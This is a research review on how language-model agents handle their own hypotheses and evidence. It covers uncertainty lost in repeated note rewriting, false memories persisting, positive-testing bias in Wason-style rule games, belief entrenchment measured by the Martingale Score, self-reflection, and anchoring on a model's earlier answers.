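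An agent that repeatedly condenses its notes works from its own earlier rewrites. When Belem and colleagues had models repeatedly rewrite sentences from radiology reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. The radiology reports contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty, so the models had more to remove. Notes about an unsolved fault may also contain many expressions of uncertainty and keep losing them over several rounds.

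More capable models didn't reliably preserve certainty when paraphrasing. When models rewrote scientific findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the level of certainty in 56% of cases, compared with 75% for Haiku, but the largest GPT-5.4 model did no better than the smallest. Telling models to preserve both meaning and certainty reduced the share of altered paraphrases from 51% to 40%, and the remaining errors overstated certainty about as often as they understated it.

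### What happens to an error in memory

In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers deliberately altered facts in an agent's memory. By the end of the conversation, 80% of the false facts remained. The false facts raised the share of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and 97% of those wrong answers cited the false record. When the model had to look for the fault without being told that its answer was wrong, it found none in two thirds of these cases. Even when told, it mostly attributed the error to the way it had answered, because the record seemed to support the answer.

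In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) followed individual claims through one run of an agent that rewrote its memory at every step. Some false claims survived even though the agent had received observations that corrected them. A single run can't establish how often this happens. Choi and colleagues also warn that an agent that simply discards old information may lose correct facts along with the errors.

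Deleting the false claim may not be enough either. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe what they call error reproduction. When an agent follows a bad rule, the scaffold stores a record of what it did. If someone deletes only the rule, a model that looks for lessons in the record may infer the same rule again. In the shop, an engineer could delete "the cache is stale" but leave a log with ten cache clearings and no server checks.

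Wang and colleagues compared agents that stored the guidance they had inferred from past tasks with agents that discarded it after one use. Both kinds of agent kept records of their actions. Discarding the guidance worked better in all four comparisons. The gain was 28 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout on simulated household tasks, but only 3 for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, which succeeded more than 90% of the time either way. Stored guidance could also do harm by being irrelevant to a new task, so these gains don't measure the effect of repeating errors alone.

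In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents over a longer period. The agents answered questions using randomly selected records from a store, then added each answer as a new record, and no records were ever removed. In the main experiment, 90% of the records were false at the start. Of 220 runs, 173 ended with a store that was still mostly false, 39 ended with one that was mostly true, and only 8 ended in between. As in Rabin and Schrag's model, runs with the same starting conditions went to opposite extremes, so the average result describes hardly any of them.

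More capable models also ended up with mostly false stores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in all 20 of its runs. Whether a store would end up mostly true or mostly false was usually clear within the first few steps, and the timing of correct information mattered more than the amount. A filter that admitted only records consistent with the rest of the store made the problem worse, because most of the store was false.

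These agents had a much harder task than most, since they started with a mostly false memory and usually had no outside source to check. Prior knowledge helped. When every record they retrieved was false, models copied the error 71% of the time for the real-world facts they knew least about and 41% of the time for those they knew best. Selecting records by similarity to the question, as many real systems do, changed the share of runs that ended in error by 50 percentage points.

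## Do language models run tests that could prove them wrong?

An agent chooses its own tests, so it may never run one that could contradict a false hypothesis. Psychologists have used Wason's number-rule game since 1960 to study how people choose tests, and researchers now give language models versions of it.

### The 2-4-6 game

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 followed a simple rule. To discover it, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set followed the rule. When they felt highly confident, they announced a rule. If it was wrong, they could carry on for up to 45 minutes.

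The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Six students got it right on their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule, and one never announced a rule. Nearly all the wrong rules were too specific, such as "increasing intervals of two".

Suppose a player believes the rule is "even numbers rising by two" and proposes 8-10-12. The answer is yes, as the player expected. But it would also be yes if the rule were "increasing numbers", so the likelihood ratio between the two rules is 1 and their relative odds don't change. The answer does eliminate some other ideas, such as "numbers that add up to twelve", which one student announced. Still, the player could propose 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and so on forever, and get a yes each time, without learning that the real rule is broader.

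All of these are positive tests, because the player expects a yes if the hypothesis is true. In a negative test, the player expects a no. For example, the player might try 6-4-2 and get a no, but this doesn't help either, since both rules exclude 6-4-2. To find the mistake, the player needs to try numbers that the hypothesis excludes and the true rule allows, such as 2-4-7. A yes to these refutes "even numbers rising by two".

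The six students whose first announced rule was right tried more sets that went against their stated reasons than sets that fitted them, with an average ratio of 1.79. The ratio was 0.24 for the 22 who announced a wrong rule, and 15 of them tried no sets that went against their reasons. The 22 also stopped sooner, after an average of 3.7 sets, compared with 8 for the successful students.

Some students held on to a rule after Wason told them it was wrong. More than half the time, the next set of numbers they tried still fitted the rejected rule. One student announced that the middle number was the mean of the other two. After Wason rejected this, she announced that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third. This is the same rule in different words, but she seems to have thought it was new.

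### When can a positive test refute a hypothesis?

*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) showed that positive tests worked badly in Wason's task because he had deliberately chosen a rule much broader than the ideas that 2-4-6 brings to mind. Positive tests can work well with other rules. For years, many psychologists had taken Wason's result as proof that people test their ideas badly.

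The table shows the five ways a hypothesis can relate to the true rule. In each case, the player believes the rule is "numbers rising by two".

| The hypothesis is | True rule | Positive test that refutes it | Negative test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| too narrow | increasing numbers | none exists | 2-4-7 (answer: yes) |
| too broad | consecutive even numbers | 1-3-5 (answer: no) | none exists |
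| partly overlapping | three even numbers | 1-3-5 (answer: no) | 4-6-2 (answer: yes) |
| entirely separate | decreasing numbers | any, such as 6-8-10 (answer: no) | 9-5-1 (answer: yes) |
| correct | numbers rising by two | none exists | none exists |

The "entirely separate" case can easily arise when an agent has blamed the wrong part of a system. Wason's game rules it out because the player knows from the start that 2-4-6 fits the rule.

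The shop's agent has a hypothesis that partly overlaps with the truth. If the cache is stale, cached pages should show the old price and other pages shouldn't. If one server is at fault, some cached pages will come from good servers and show the right price, and some uncached pages will come from the bad server and show the old one. Either kind of page could expose the mistake, so the agent could find it with positive tests alone, by checking enough cached pages.

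Klayman and Ha point out that "seeking disconfirmation" can mean either running negative tests or running whichever test is most likely to show that the hypothesis is wrong. Good scientific practice requires the second, which is often a positive test.

A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 page loads show the old price. The agent's hypothesis also picks out 100 loads, and it is right about 70 of them. It is therefore wrong about the other 30, and it also misses 30 of the loads that do show the old price. A positive test checks one of the 100 loads that the hypothesis picks out and has a 30% chance of refuting it. A negative test checks one of the other 900 and has only a 3.3% chance. In general, if a hypothesis picks out about the right number of cases, and p is the share of all cases that have the property, then

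P(a positive test refutes it) / P(a negative test refutes it) = (1 − p) / p

Here p is 0.1, so a positive test is nine times as likely to expose the error. Positive tests have the advantage whenever p is below 0.5. Klayman and Ha argue that this is true of most real investigations, since people usually want to explain something uncommon, such as a disease or a fault. Wason's rule was also fairly uncommon, since only about one in six sets of three numbers is in increasing order. But the students' hypotheses were far too narrow for the formula to apply, as "even numbers rising by two" covers a tiny fraction of those sets.

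A preference for positive tests is not always a bias. To judge an agent's tests, a researcher has to know how the agent's hypothesis related to the truth when it ran them.

### A version of the game for language models

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers in Wason's 2-4-6 game with words, partly because models' training data probably includes descriptions of the original game. The hidden rule is a broad category: animal, artifact (a man-made object), body part, food or plant. The player starts with three items from a narrower category inside it. On each turn, the player either tests three new items, stating its hypothesis and reasons, or guesses the rule. A second copy of the same model, the oracle, is given the rule and answers whether all three items fit. A wrong guess uses up a turn but doesn't end the game, which lasts up to 20 turns. Twelve models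 each played the same 100 games.

In one game, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat was given a thermoreceptor, a lateral line (a sense organ in fish) and a third eye. After three tests it guessed "sensory organs or sensory receptors", which was wrong. Two turns later it tested heart, kidney and lung. If the rule had been about the senses, these should not have fit, but they did. The model then guessed "anatomical body parts" and won.

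GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% of its games, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B won 68%, and GLM-5 won 58%. All three are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The instruction-tuned models, which answer more directly, won less often, with DeepSeek-V3.1 at 41% and the others between 33% and 35%. The smallest models did worst, even though they are also reasoning models. Qwen3.5-9B won 21% and GPT-5-Nano won 12%.

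Bertolazzi and colleagues define "confirmation bias" as the share of a player's tests that are positive. This share was between 66% and 82% for the instruction-tuned models, but 39% for GPT-5-Mini, 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 24% for GPT-OSS-20B. Models with a higher share of positive tests tended to win fewer games, with a rank correlation of −0.78 (−1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other).

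A regression on all 1,200 games that controlled for differences in overall ability between models showed the same pattern. The odds of winning were about 63 times higher with no positive tests than with only positive tests. The published estimates imply that a typical model would win about 75% of games if a fifth of its tests were positive, 47% if half were, and 20% if four fifths were. A human annotator checked a sample of the oracle's answers for errors, and the errors made little difference.

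Bertolazzi and colleagues then had GPT-5-Mini label how the player's hypothesis related to the true rule at every test. For almost every model, the hypothesis was too narrow in more than half of the tests, as the design intended. Based on these labels, the share of tests that refuted the current hypothesis ranged from 18% for Llama-4-Maverick, an instruction-tuned model, to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B.

Models tended to start with a narrow category and move to broader ones in the games they won, but in lost games they more often switched to a hypothesis that only partly overlapped with the rule. For GPT-5.2-Chat, the share of such hypotheses was 27 percentage points higher in lost games than in won games. The stronger models also began to propose rules about the words themselves, such as every item starting with the same letter. GPT-5.2-Chat did this at least once in 92% of its lost games and GLM-5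 in 98%. Lost games run for all 20 turns, while GPT-5.2-Chat needed fewer than six on average to win, so it had many more turns in which to run out of sensible ideas when it lost.

### Does positive testing explain the failures?

Bertolazzi and colleagues call negative testing the primary driver of success. This result was almost inevitable in their games, because they chose the starting items so that players would begin with hypotheses that only a negative test can refute. The design also mostly explains the correlation of −0.94 they report between a model's share of positive tests and the share of its tests that refuted a hypothesis. The players' narrow first guesses are reasonable. Three man-made objects picked at random would rarely all be electrical parts, so a player who sees a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid has good reason to suspect a rule about electrical parts.

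The regression can't establish the direction of causation. GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were 20% positive in the games it won and 50% positive in those it lost. This is better evidence than a comparison between models because the model is the same in both groups, but the games differ in difficulty. GPT-5.2-Chat won every game about animals, while most models won at most 30% of the games about artifacts, which also had the highest share of positive tests. If a player can't think of a broader category, nothing outside its current hypothesis seems worth testing, and this lack of ideas would cause both the positive tests and the loss.

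The way the study counted positive tests is also a problem. The oracle, which was the same model as the player, classified each test by what the player seemed to intend, so weak models classified their own tests. The human annotator checked the oracle's answers but not these classifications.

Some models don't fit the pattern. GPT-OSS-20B ran a smaller share of positive tests than GPT-5.2-Chat and refuted its own hypotheses more often, yet it won fewer games. Llama-4-Maverick had one of the highest shares of positive tests, at 82%, and refuted its hypotheses less often than GPT-5-Nano, but won nearly three times as many games. Llama made about seven guesses per game, and a player that guesses wrong learns for certain that its hypothesis is false. An agent looking for a real fault seldom gets such definite feedback.

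One of GPT-5.2-Chat's lost games suggests another cause of failure. The starting items were the relay, primary coil and solenoid, and the rule was "artifact". The model ran 14 tests, nine of them negative. By turn 4, its tests had shown that capacitors, gears and springs fitted the rule and that happiness and freedom didn't. It guessed "tangible physical objects", which was too broad. At turn 11 it came close with "man-made components of engineered systems". It then guessed that every word contained the letter "o", on the grounds that "chair", "car" and "computer" all do. But "chair" and "car" don't, and neither does "relay", one of the starting items. Later tests showed that desks, sofas and lamps also fitted, but the model never guessed "man-made objects".

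The model already had the results it needed in this game but failed to compare its new hypotheses with them, so more negative tests wouldn't have helped. Agarwal and Yamada's method checks every hypothesis against all the past cases to prevent this mistake.

Jhaveri and colleagues also found that models mostly ran positive tests in Wason's number game. When the researchers switched on thinking mode in three Qwen models, the models found the rule more often, but a smaller proportion of their tests were negative. Models can therefore get better at finding rules even if their tests remain one-sided.

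### Results from other tasks

Rule-discovery games don't have to favour negative tests. *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, 2026) used the card game Eleusis, in which a player finds a secret rule by playing cards and seeing which ones the rule allows. The 26 rules ranged from "only red cards" to patterns that depend on the previous card. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 found the rule in 95% of its rounds. Many of the rules were easy, and Louapre didn't analyse whether models preferred cards that fitted their hypotheses. But the result shows that a model from the same family as FalsifyBench's winner can nearly always correct its early guesses in a game that isn't designed to mislead it.

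The Eleusis games also show that models can make their hypotheses too narrow without a researcher's help. In one round, the rule was that ranks repeat in pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 worked this out, but added that the cards must alternate between spades and diamonds and that each rank could appear only twice. A model can learn that such a condition is unnecessary only by playing a card that breaks it. Not all models habitually added conditions, since most models' rules were on average about as complex as the true ones.

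The models were overconfident. When they said they were 80% sure of a rule, they were often right only about 20% of the time. Whichever kind of test it prefers, an overconfident agent may quit testing too early, like the students who stopped after three or four sets of numbers.

A fault-finding task is closer to what agents do in practice. In *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?*, McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026) had 12 models diagnose a simulated espresso machine with one of nine faults. On each turn, the agent named a fault, chose one of four actions, such as warming up the boiler, and picked a sensor to read. The simulator then indicated if the diagnosis was wrong. Another language model judged about half of the actions likely to help confirm the agent's diagnosis. McCabe and colleagues find this surprising because the simulator was about to show whether the diagnosis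 was right anyway, so an action that helped distinguish between the other faults would have been more useful.

That figure is weak evidence of bias. An agent picking at random from the four available actions might also choose a "confirming" one half the time, and McCabe and colleagues give no random baseline. Warming up the boiler can also count as confirming a suspected heating fault, even though the result could rule that fault out. Agents sensibly chose more actions that went against their diagnosis when they were less certain at the start.

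Three open-weight Nemotron models often ran out of turns, apparently because they lost track of which faults the simulator had already ruled out. An agent has ten turns and there are only nine faults, so even random guessing would succeed if the agent never repeated a rejected diagnosis. When the scaffold listed the remaining faults, the share of attempts that ran out of turns fell below 8%. This failure could be mistaken for stubborn attachment to a wrong hypothesis.

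A more direct way to judge a test is to calculate how much its result should narrow down the possible rules. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) did this for agents that look at pictures of coloured block arrangements, some of which follow a hidden rule, and then design new arrangements to test. The agents built on general-purpose vision-language models designed less informative tests than a program that arranged the blocks at random. This is stronger evidence of poor testing than a count of positive tests, because it measures what the agent could have learned. It doesn't show that the agents were trying to confirm their hypotheses, since repeating an earlier test can also be uninformative.

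The most recent model in that study, GPT-5.6 Terra with low reasoning effort, found the rule in 34% of games when working directly from the pictures. People found it in 73%, although they played only six of the 28 games. Before each test, players had to predict whether the new arrangement would follow the rule, and they could guess the rule only if the prediction was correct. Terra's predictions were right 36% of the time, so most of its tests produced a result it hadn't expected, even if they may have been poorly chosen.

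## Do language models change their minds when the evidence goes against them?

A well-chosen test helps only if the agent responds properly to the result. When the old price comes back in the online shop, the agent can lower its confidence that the cache is stale, or it can write "stale again" and keep its hypothesis. To find out whether models systematically resist evidence, researchers study how their beliefs change across many questions, and one of the tests they use comes from probability theory.

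### Why a rational change of mind is unpredictable

Suppose the shop's agent has cleared the cache and is about to check whether the old price has come back. It gives the stale cache a probability of 0.6 and the faulty server 0.4. As before, the old price returns with probability 0.4 if the cache is stale and 0.8 if a server is at fault, so the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56. If the old price returns, the probability of the cache explanation falls to 0.43. If it doesn't, the probability rises to 0.82. The average of these, weighted by how likely each is, is

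0.56 × 0.43 + 0.44 × 0.82 ≈ 0.60

which is where the agent started. It knows that its belief will move, but on average it expects no change. This is the martingale property:

E[new belief − old belief | old belief] = 0

If the agent expected to be more confident after the check, it would already have a reason to be more confident now.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test. They collect a model's beliefs on many questions, before and after some reasoning, and fit a straight line:

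change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × old belief

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. For a rational reasoner, it should be about zero. A positive score means high probabilities tend to rise compared with low ones, which is belief entrenchment. A negative score means beliefs tend to swing back, as they would if the reasoner overreacted to new information.

With a score of 0.1, the updates to two beliefs that start at 0.8 and 0.3 will differ by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.05 on average. If β₀ is −0.05, for example, the first belief rises to 0.83 and the second falls to 0.28. He and colleagues calculate their scores for each step of reasoning, so the effect can build up. If the same line applied at every step, the belief that started at 0.8 would reach 0.98 after five steps.

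### Do beliefs harden as a model reasons?

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question. Some were forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, two websites where people predict events. Others were opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their views. The rest asked whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models reasoned step by step, and GPT-4o, as the judge, assigned a probability to each step.

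The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, topic and system prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for opinions. Instructing models in the system prompt to consider that they might be wrong barely changed the overall average, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no system prompt.

A third prompt told models to argue only for what they already believed. This should have raised the score, and in forecasting it did for five of the six models. But all three negative scores came from this prompt, in the paper reviews. So the score doesn't always track one-sided reasoning, even when models are told to reason that way.

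He and colleagues also had two copies of a model debate each question from opposite sides. In forecasting, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, and none differed significantly from zero. In paper reviews, all 18 were positive, and 13 were higher than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. They estimate that debate reduces entrenchment overall, but the effect depends heavily on the topic.

In forecasting, setups with more entrenchment tended to make less accurate predictions. He et al. measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Setups with a Martingale Score near zero had Brier scores slightly below 0.25, while those with a Martingale Score of about 0.04 had Brier scores above it. Because the setups used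 different models and prompts, a third factor, such as general ability, could affect both entrenchment and accuracy. He et al. didn't establish the same link for paper reviews.

### Caution that wears off

A model that starts out underconfident can also get a positive score. Suppose a model prefers the correct answer on 70% of questions. It first gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.6, then raises this to 0.7 after some reasoning. Anyone who knew its first belief could predict the direction of the change, so the model violates the martingale property. But its final confidence matches its accuracy, and its Brier score has improved from 0.22 to 0.21.

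A second model also moves from 0.6 to 0.7, but it leans the right way only 60% of the time. Its original confidence was correct and its new confidence is too high, so its Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.25. Both models have the same Martingale Score. The link between the score and poor forecasts suggests that many of the tested setups were more like the second model. He and colleagues also report that reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, but this doesn't help to distinguish the two cases, because any model that is right more than half the time gets closer to the truth, on average, by becoming more extreme.

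The judging procedure could also produce positive scores. The judge received the whole chain of reasoning at once and filled in a probability for each step, with instructions to consider only the steps up to that point. If the chain's conclusion influenced the early ratings, they would lean towards it, and even a perfectly rational chain would get a positive score. Random errors in the early ratings would have the opposite effect. The judge's ratings agreed well with those of two human evaluators, but this doesn't rule out the problem.

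More importantly for agents, He and colleagues gave the models no new evidence while they reasoned. They tested how models develop their own first thoughts and left the response to outside evidence for future work. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied the same score to models that chose batches of experiments and then saw the results. The slope was negative, which points to over-reaction and, according to the study, rules out entrenchment. Most of the over-reaction came at the first update, when the models largely overwrote their earlier beliefs. Random errors in measuring beliefs would also make the slope negative, but the result was similar whether the researchers inferred beliefs from the models' reasoning or from their choice of experiments.

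### When a model checks its own answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep going, apparently to check it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how often this changes the answer. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, using five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked each point where a solution reached a possible answer. Kang and colleagues call the text between one such answer and the next a reflection.

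More than 90% of reflections ended with the same answer or with another correct one. For most models, under 2% of reflections replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Yet the text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of what the models wrote.

Many first answers were right and needed no correction, so these figures are not as bad as they sound. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, solved 84.7% of the problems on average, and 80.9% when Kang and colleagues stopped it at about the point where it reached its first answer. So about 19% of its first answers were wrong, and further reasoning fixed a net 3.8 percentage points, or about a fifth of them. On AIME 2025, a hard math competition, stopping early lowered the model's accuracy from 70.8% to 65.0%.

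A fairer measure is how often a right answer follows a wrong one. Kang and colleagues report that this happened only 4% to 6% of the time in two small models they trained on solutions from Qwen3-8B. Giving the models more examples of successful corrections during training didn't raise the rate. So the models tended to repeat their mistakes, but they had no outside result showing that an answer was wrong, and a model may repeat a wrong answer because it can't find a better one.

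In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write four questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test without copying existing ones. The test consists of trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people want to say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. When a question failed, the researchers told the model, which then explained the failure, wrote itself some advice and tried again.

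Of the retries that failed, 85.4% failed in the same way as before. But the models made a few kinds of mistake very often, so many repeats would occur by chance. Weatherhead and colleagues put the chance level at 74.7%, about 11 percentage points lower. In one example, OpenAI's o4-mini picked a well-known riddle about lily pads and wrongly stated that it wasn't part of the test. After the riddle failed, the model justified the same choice and submitted it again.

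The share of valid questions still rose from 0.23 to 0.44. But if each retry had the same 0.23 chance of success as a first attempt, a second chance alone would raise the share to 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.41. The models therefore gained little from knowing what had gone wrong. They did somewhat better than this calculation predicts when looking for existing trick questions (0.60 against 0.49), and slightly worse when inventing new ones (0.28 against 0.31). Models marketed for their reasoning ability had no advantage. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and each completed only eight sessions.

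### When a new fact overturns a conclusion

In both of these studies, the model had to find its own mistake. A more direct test is to give it a fact that clearly overturns its conclusion, and *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) does this with generated conversations. For example, a model might be told that a Zibber is made of titanium, that titanium objects are generally heavy, and that heavy objects generally sink. If asked whether the Zibber sinks, it should answer yes, until it is told that the Zibber is an exception and isn't heavy. The objects have invented names, so a model can't answer from memory, and a program works out the correct answer after each update.

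Sadhu and colleagues looked at updates that came right after a model answered "yes". Some supported that answer, and others should have changed it to "no". The bias gap is the model's accuracy on the supporting updates minus its accuracy on the contrary ones. The researchers measured this gap for chains of general rules like the one above, which they call default reasoning, and for inheritance, where members of a category share its properties unless something blocks them. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models.

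| Model | Default: supporting | Default: contrary | Inheritance: supporting | Inheritance: contrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0 | 3.5 | 95.8 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1 | 20.3 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4 | 90.7 | 93.5 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 30.7 | 91.8 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.3 | 90.8 |

The study covered ten model setups and both kinds of reasoning. Sadhu and colleagues could test 19 of the 20 combinations for bias, and 17 had a statistically significant gap in the expected direction. One of those gaps was negligible, at 0.008. The largest was 0.935, for GPT-5.1 on default reasoning, where the model almost never changed "yes" to "no" when it should have.

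A large gap between accuracy on supporting and contrary updates could come from a tendency to say "yes" rather than from confirmation bias. A model gets the supporting updates right by sticking with "yes" and the contrary ones right by changing its answer, so a model that always said "yes" would have the largest possible gap, whatever it believed. To rule this out, we would need to know whether models that have answered "no" also resist evidence for "yes", but the bias analysis leaves those updates out.

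The models also had to reply with a single word, so those without a thinking mode had no room to work through the rules. When Qwen3-32B could think first, its gap on default reasoning fell from 0.670 to 0.008, and its gap on inheritance fell from 0.295 to 0.065, which was no longer significant. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports a similar contrast with probabilities. Models broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning, but calculated almost exactly the right probabilities over ten pieces of evidence when they could reason, in problems where a formula gives the answer. These results suggest that models can update well when they have room to reason and the evidence has a clear meaning, though an agent's evidence is often less clear.

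Reasoning models can still have a large gap, as GPT-5-mini did on default reasoning (0.668). But when the correct answer changed between the start and the end, GPT-5-mini finished with its original answer only 2% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-5.1. Its errors may often have come from moving from "yes" to "unknown" when the right answer was "no".

### Registering evidence and acting on it

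An agent can fail to register evidence, as when it writes "stale again". It can also register the evidence without acting on it, as when it blames a server but keeps clearing the cache. The two failures have different causes but can lead to the same wasted test.

To look for this difference, Sadhu and colleagues also asked after each update on default reasoning whether the new fact strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly classified 95% of the contrary updates as weakening the hypothesis, but gave the right answer about the hypothesis itself for only 20%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85% and 15%. The researchers call this pattern "know-but-don't-output".

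In the original order, the models answered the question about the hypothesis before labelling the update, which could have helped them label it correctly. When the researchers reversed the order for six models, most became much worse at labelling. Gemma-4-31B labelled 26% of the contrary updates as weakening, down from 97%, and Qwen3-32B without thinking labelled 41%, down from 80%. The bias gap stayed about the same or grew in all six, so the failure to revise was real. But much of the models' apparent ability to recognise contrary evidence depended on answering the other question first.

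The six models did not include GPT-5-mini or Llama 3.1 70B, which had shown the pattern most strongly. If GPT-5-mini was in fact answering "unknown", it had also acted on the evidence to some extent, and its two answers would be consistent, even though the task's rules required a firm "no".

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found clearer examples in a simple game. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid that it could see in full at every step. In three cases where it walked into a wall, the researchers gave the model the same grid and asked whether that direction was blocked. It correctly said yes each time. Three cases can't show how common this is, and the separate question may have drawn the model's attention to a wall it had overlooked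 when choosing its move.

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it pick a move immediately. Its preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. To see whether these changes came from corrected beliefs, they asked the model six questions about its surroundings at various points, such as whether it had the key or whether there was a wall to its left. The preferred move changed 682 times in this part of the study, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any of the six answers going from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The model may still have changed its mind about something the questions didn't cover, such as the best route.

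Its preferences were also easy to overturn. When the researchers inserted a sentence into the reasoning saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched if it had assigned a probability below 0.7 to the move it was going to make. Even when that probability was 0.95 or more, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. The sentence favoring the second choice contained no evidence, so the switching suggests that a plain assertion in an agent's context can strongly affect what it does, rather than that the model is open-minded in a healthy way. Whether it matters who wrote the assertion is a separate question.

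Agents may also get worse at updating on evidence as a task goes on. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared models' belief updates in repeated games with those that Bayes' rule requires. The internal beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B changed by about the right amount in early rounds and by too little in later ones. In early rounds, models' internal beliefs also followed Bayes' rule much more closely than their stated beliefs did. If the same is true of agents that keep notes, a note may leave out some of what the model learned from a result.

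An engineer could look for both failures in the shop by asking the agent after each result which explanation it favours, then comparing its answer with the next test it runs. But asking could change what the agent does, since Sadhu and colleagues found that swapping the order of two questions changed their models' answers.

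## Does it matter that the hypothesis is the model's own?

The shop's agent may hold on to "the cache is stale" because it wrote that sentence, or just because the sentence is in its context. If authorship is the problem, an engineer could fix it by labeling the notes as someone else's or giving them to another model. If the problem is that the hypothesis is in the context at all, another model would probably pick it up from the notes too. Researchers separate the two explanations by keeping a statement the same and changing who appears to have made it.

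### Showing a model its earlier answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models which of two latitudes was right for a given city. A second prompt then gave advice attributed to another language model, with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree with the first answer, disagree with it or give no answer. Half of the second prompts showed the model's first answer, and the other half replaced it with "xx". Models keep no memory between calls, so in the hidden trials the model had no access to its first answer.

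The main tests used Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google. It changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Comparing these rates exaggerates how much seeing the first answer made the model keep it, because a model that can't see its first answer will sometimes give a different one by chance. The model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it gave to the two options, is a better measure. When the adviser gave no answer, the model had no new information, so its confidence in its first answer should have stayed the same. Its confidence didn't change when that answer was hidden, but rose by an average of 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it was visible.

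The table shows what happened when the adviser disagreed. The last column compares the fall in confidence with the fall that Bayes' rule requires, using trials with the first answer hidden.

| Model | Changed its answer: hidden | Changed its answer: visible | Fall in confidence relative to Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.6 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.4 times |
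| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.4 times |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measured |

Three of the models were much less likely to change their first answer when they could see it. Yet they also gave contrary advice far too much weight. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The odds that the model's answer is right should fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3 / 0.7 = 1.71, a probability of 0.63. If its confidence falls 2.6 times as far as it should, it drops to about 0.36 and the model switches answers.

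With two options, a rational model should switch to a disagreeing adviser's answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's own confidence. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B usually switched if the adviser's accuracy was 70%, unless its own confidence was above 96%. Even when the adviser's accuracy was 50%, no better than chance, the model usually switched if its confidence was below 77%.

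Both effects can occur in the same trial. A visible answer raises a model's confidence, and contrary advice lowers it too far. In Gemma 3 12B the two effects partly cancelled out, leaving confidence only 0.09 too high. In GPT-4o the advice had the stronger effect, and confidence ended up 0.25 too low.

When the first answer was hidden, the models gave supporting advice almost exactly the right weight, so Kumaran and colleagues found no confirmation bias in how the models weighed it. They couldn't check this with the answer visible because confidence was already close to its maximum. Advice also differs from the evidence an agent usually gets. An adviser says outright that the model is wrong, and models trained to please people may defer to the adviser. When the old price comes back in the shop, the agent has to work out for itself that this counts against its hypothesis.

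### Crediting the answer to another model

The models might have just copied the visible answer. To check, Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two numbers was even and replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the visible answer was its own, so it was still reading the question. The bias remained even when the evidence was in the same context. In a test with fictional cities whose latitudes were all listed in the context, the model changed its answer 17.2% of the time when that answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.

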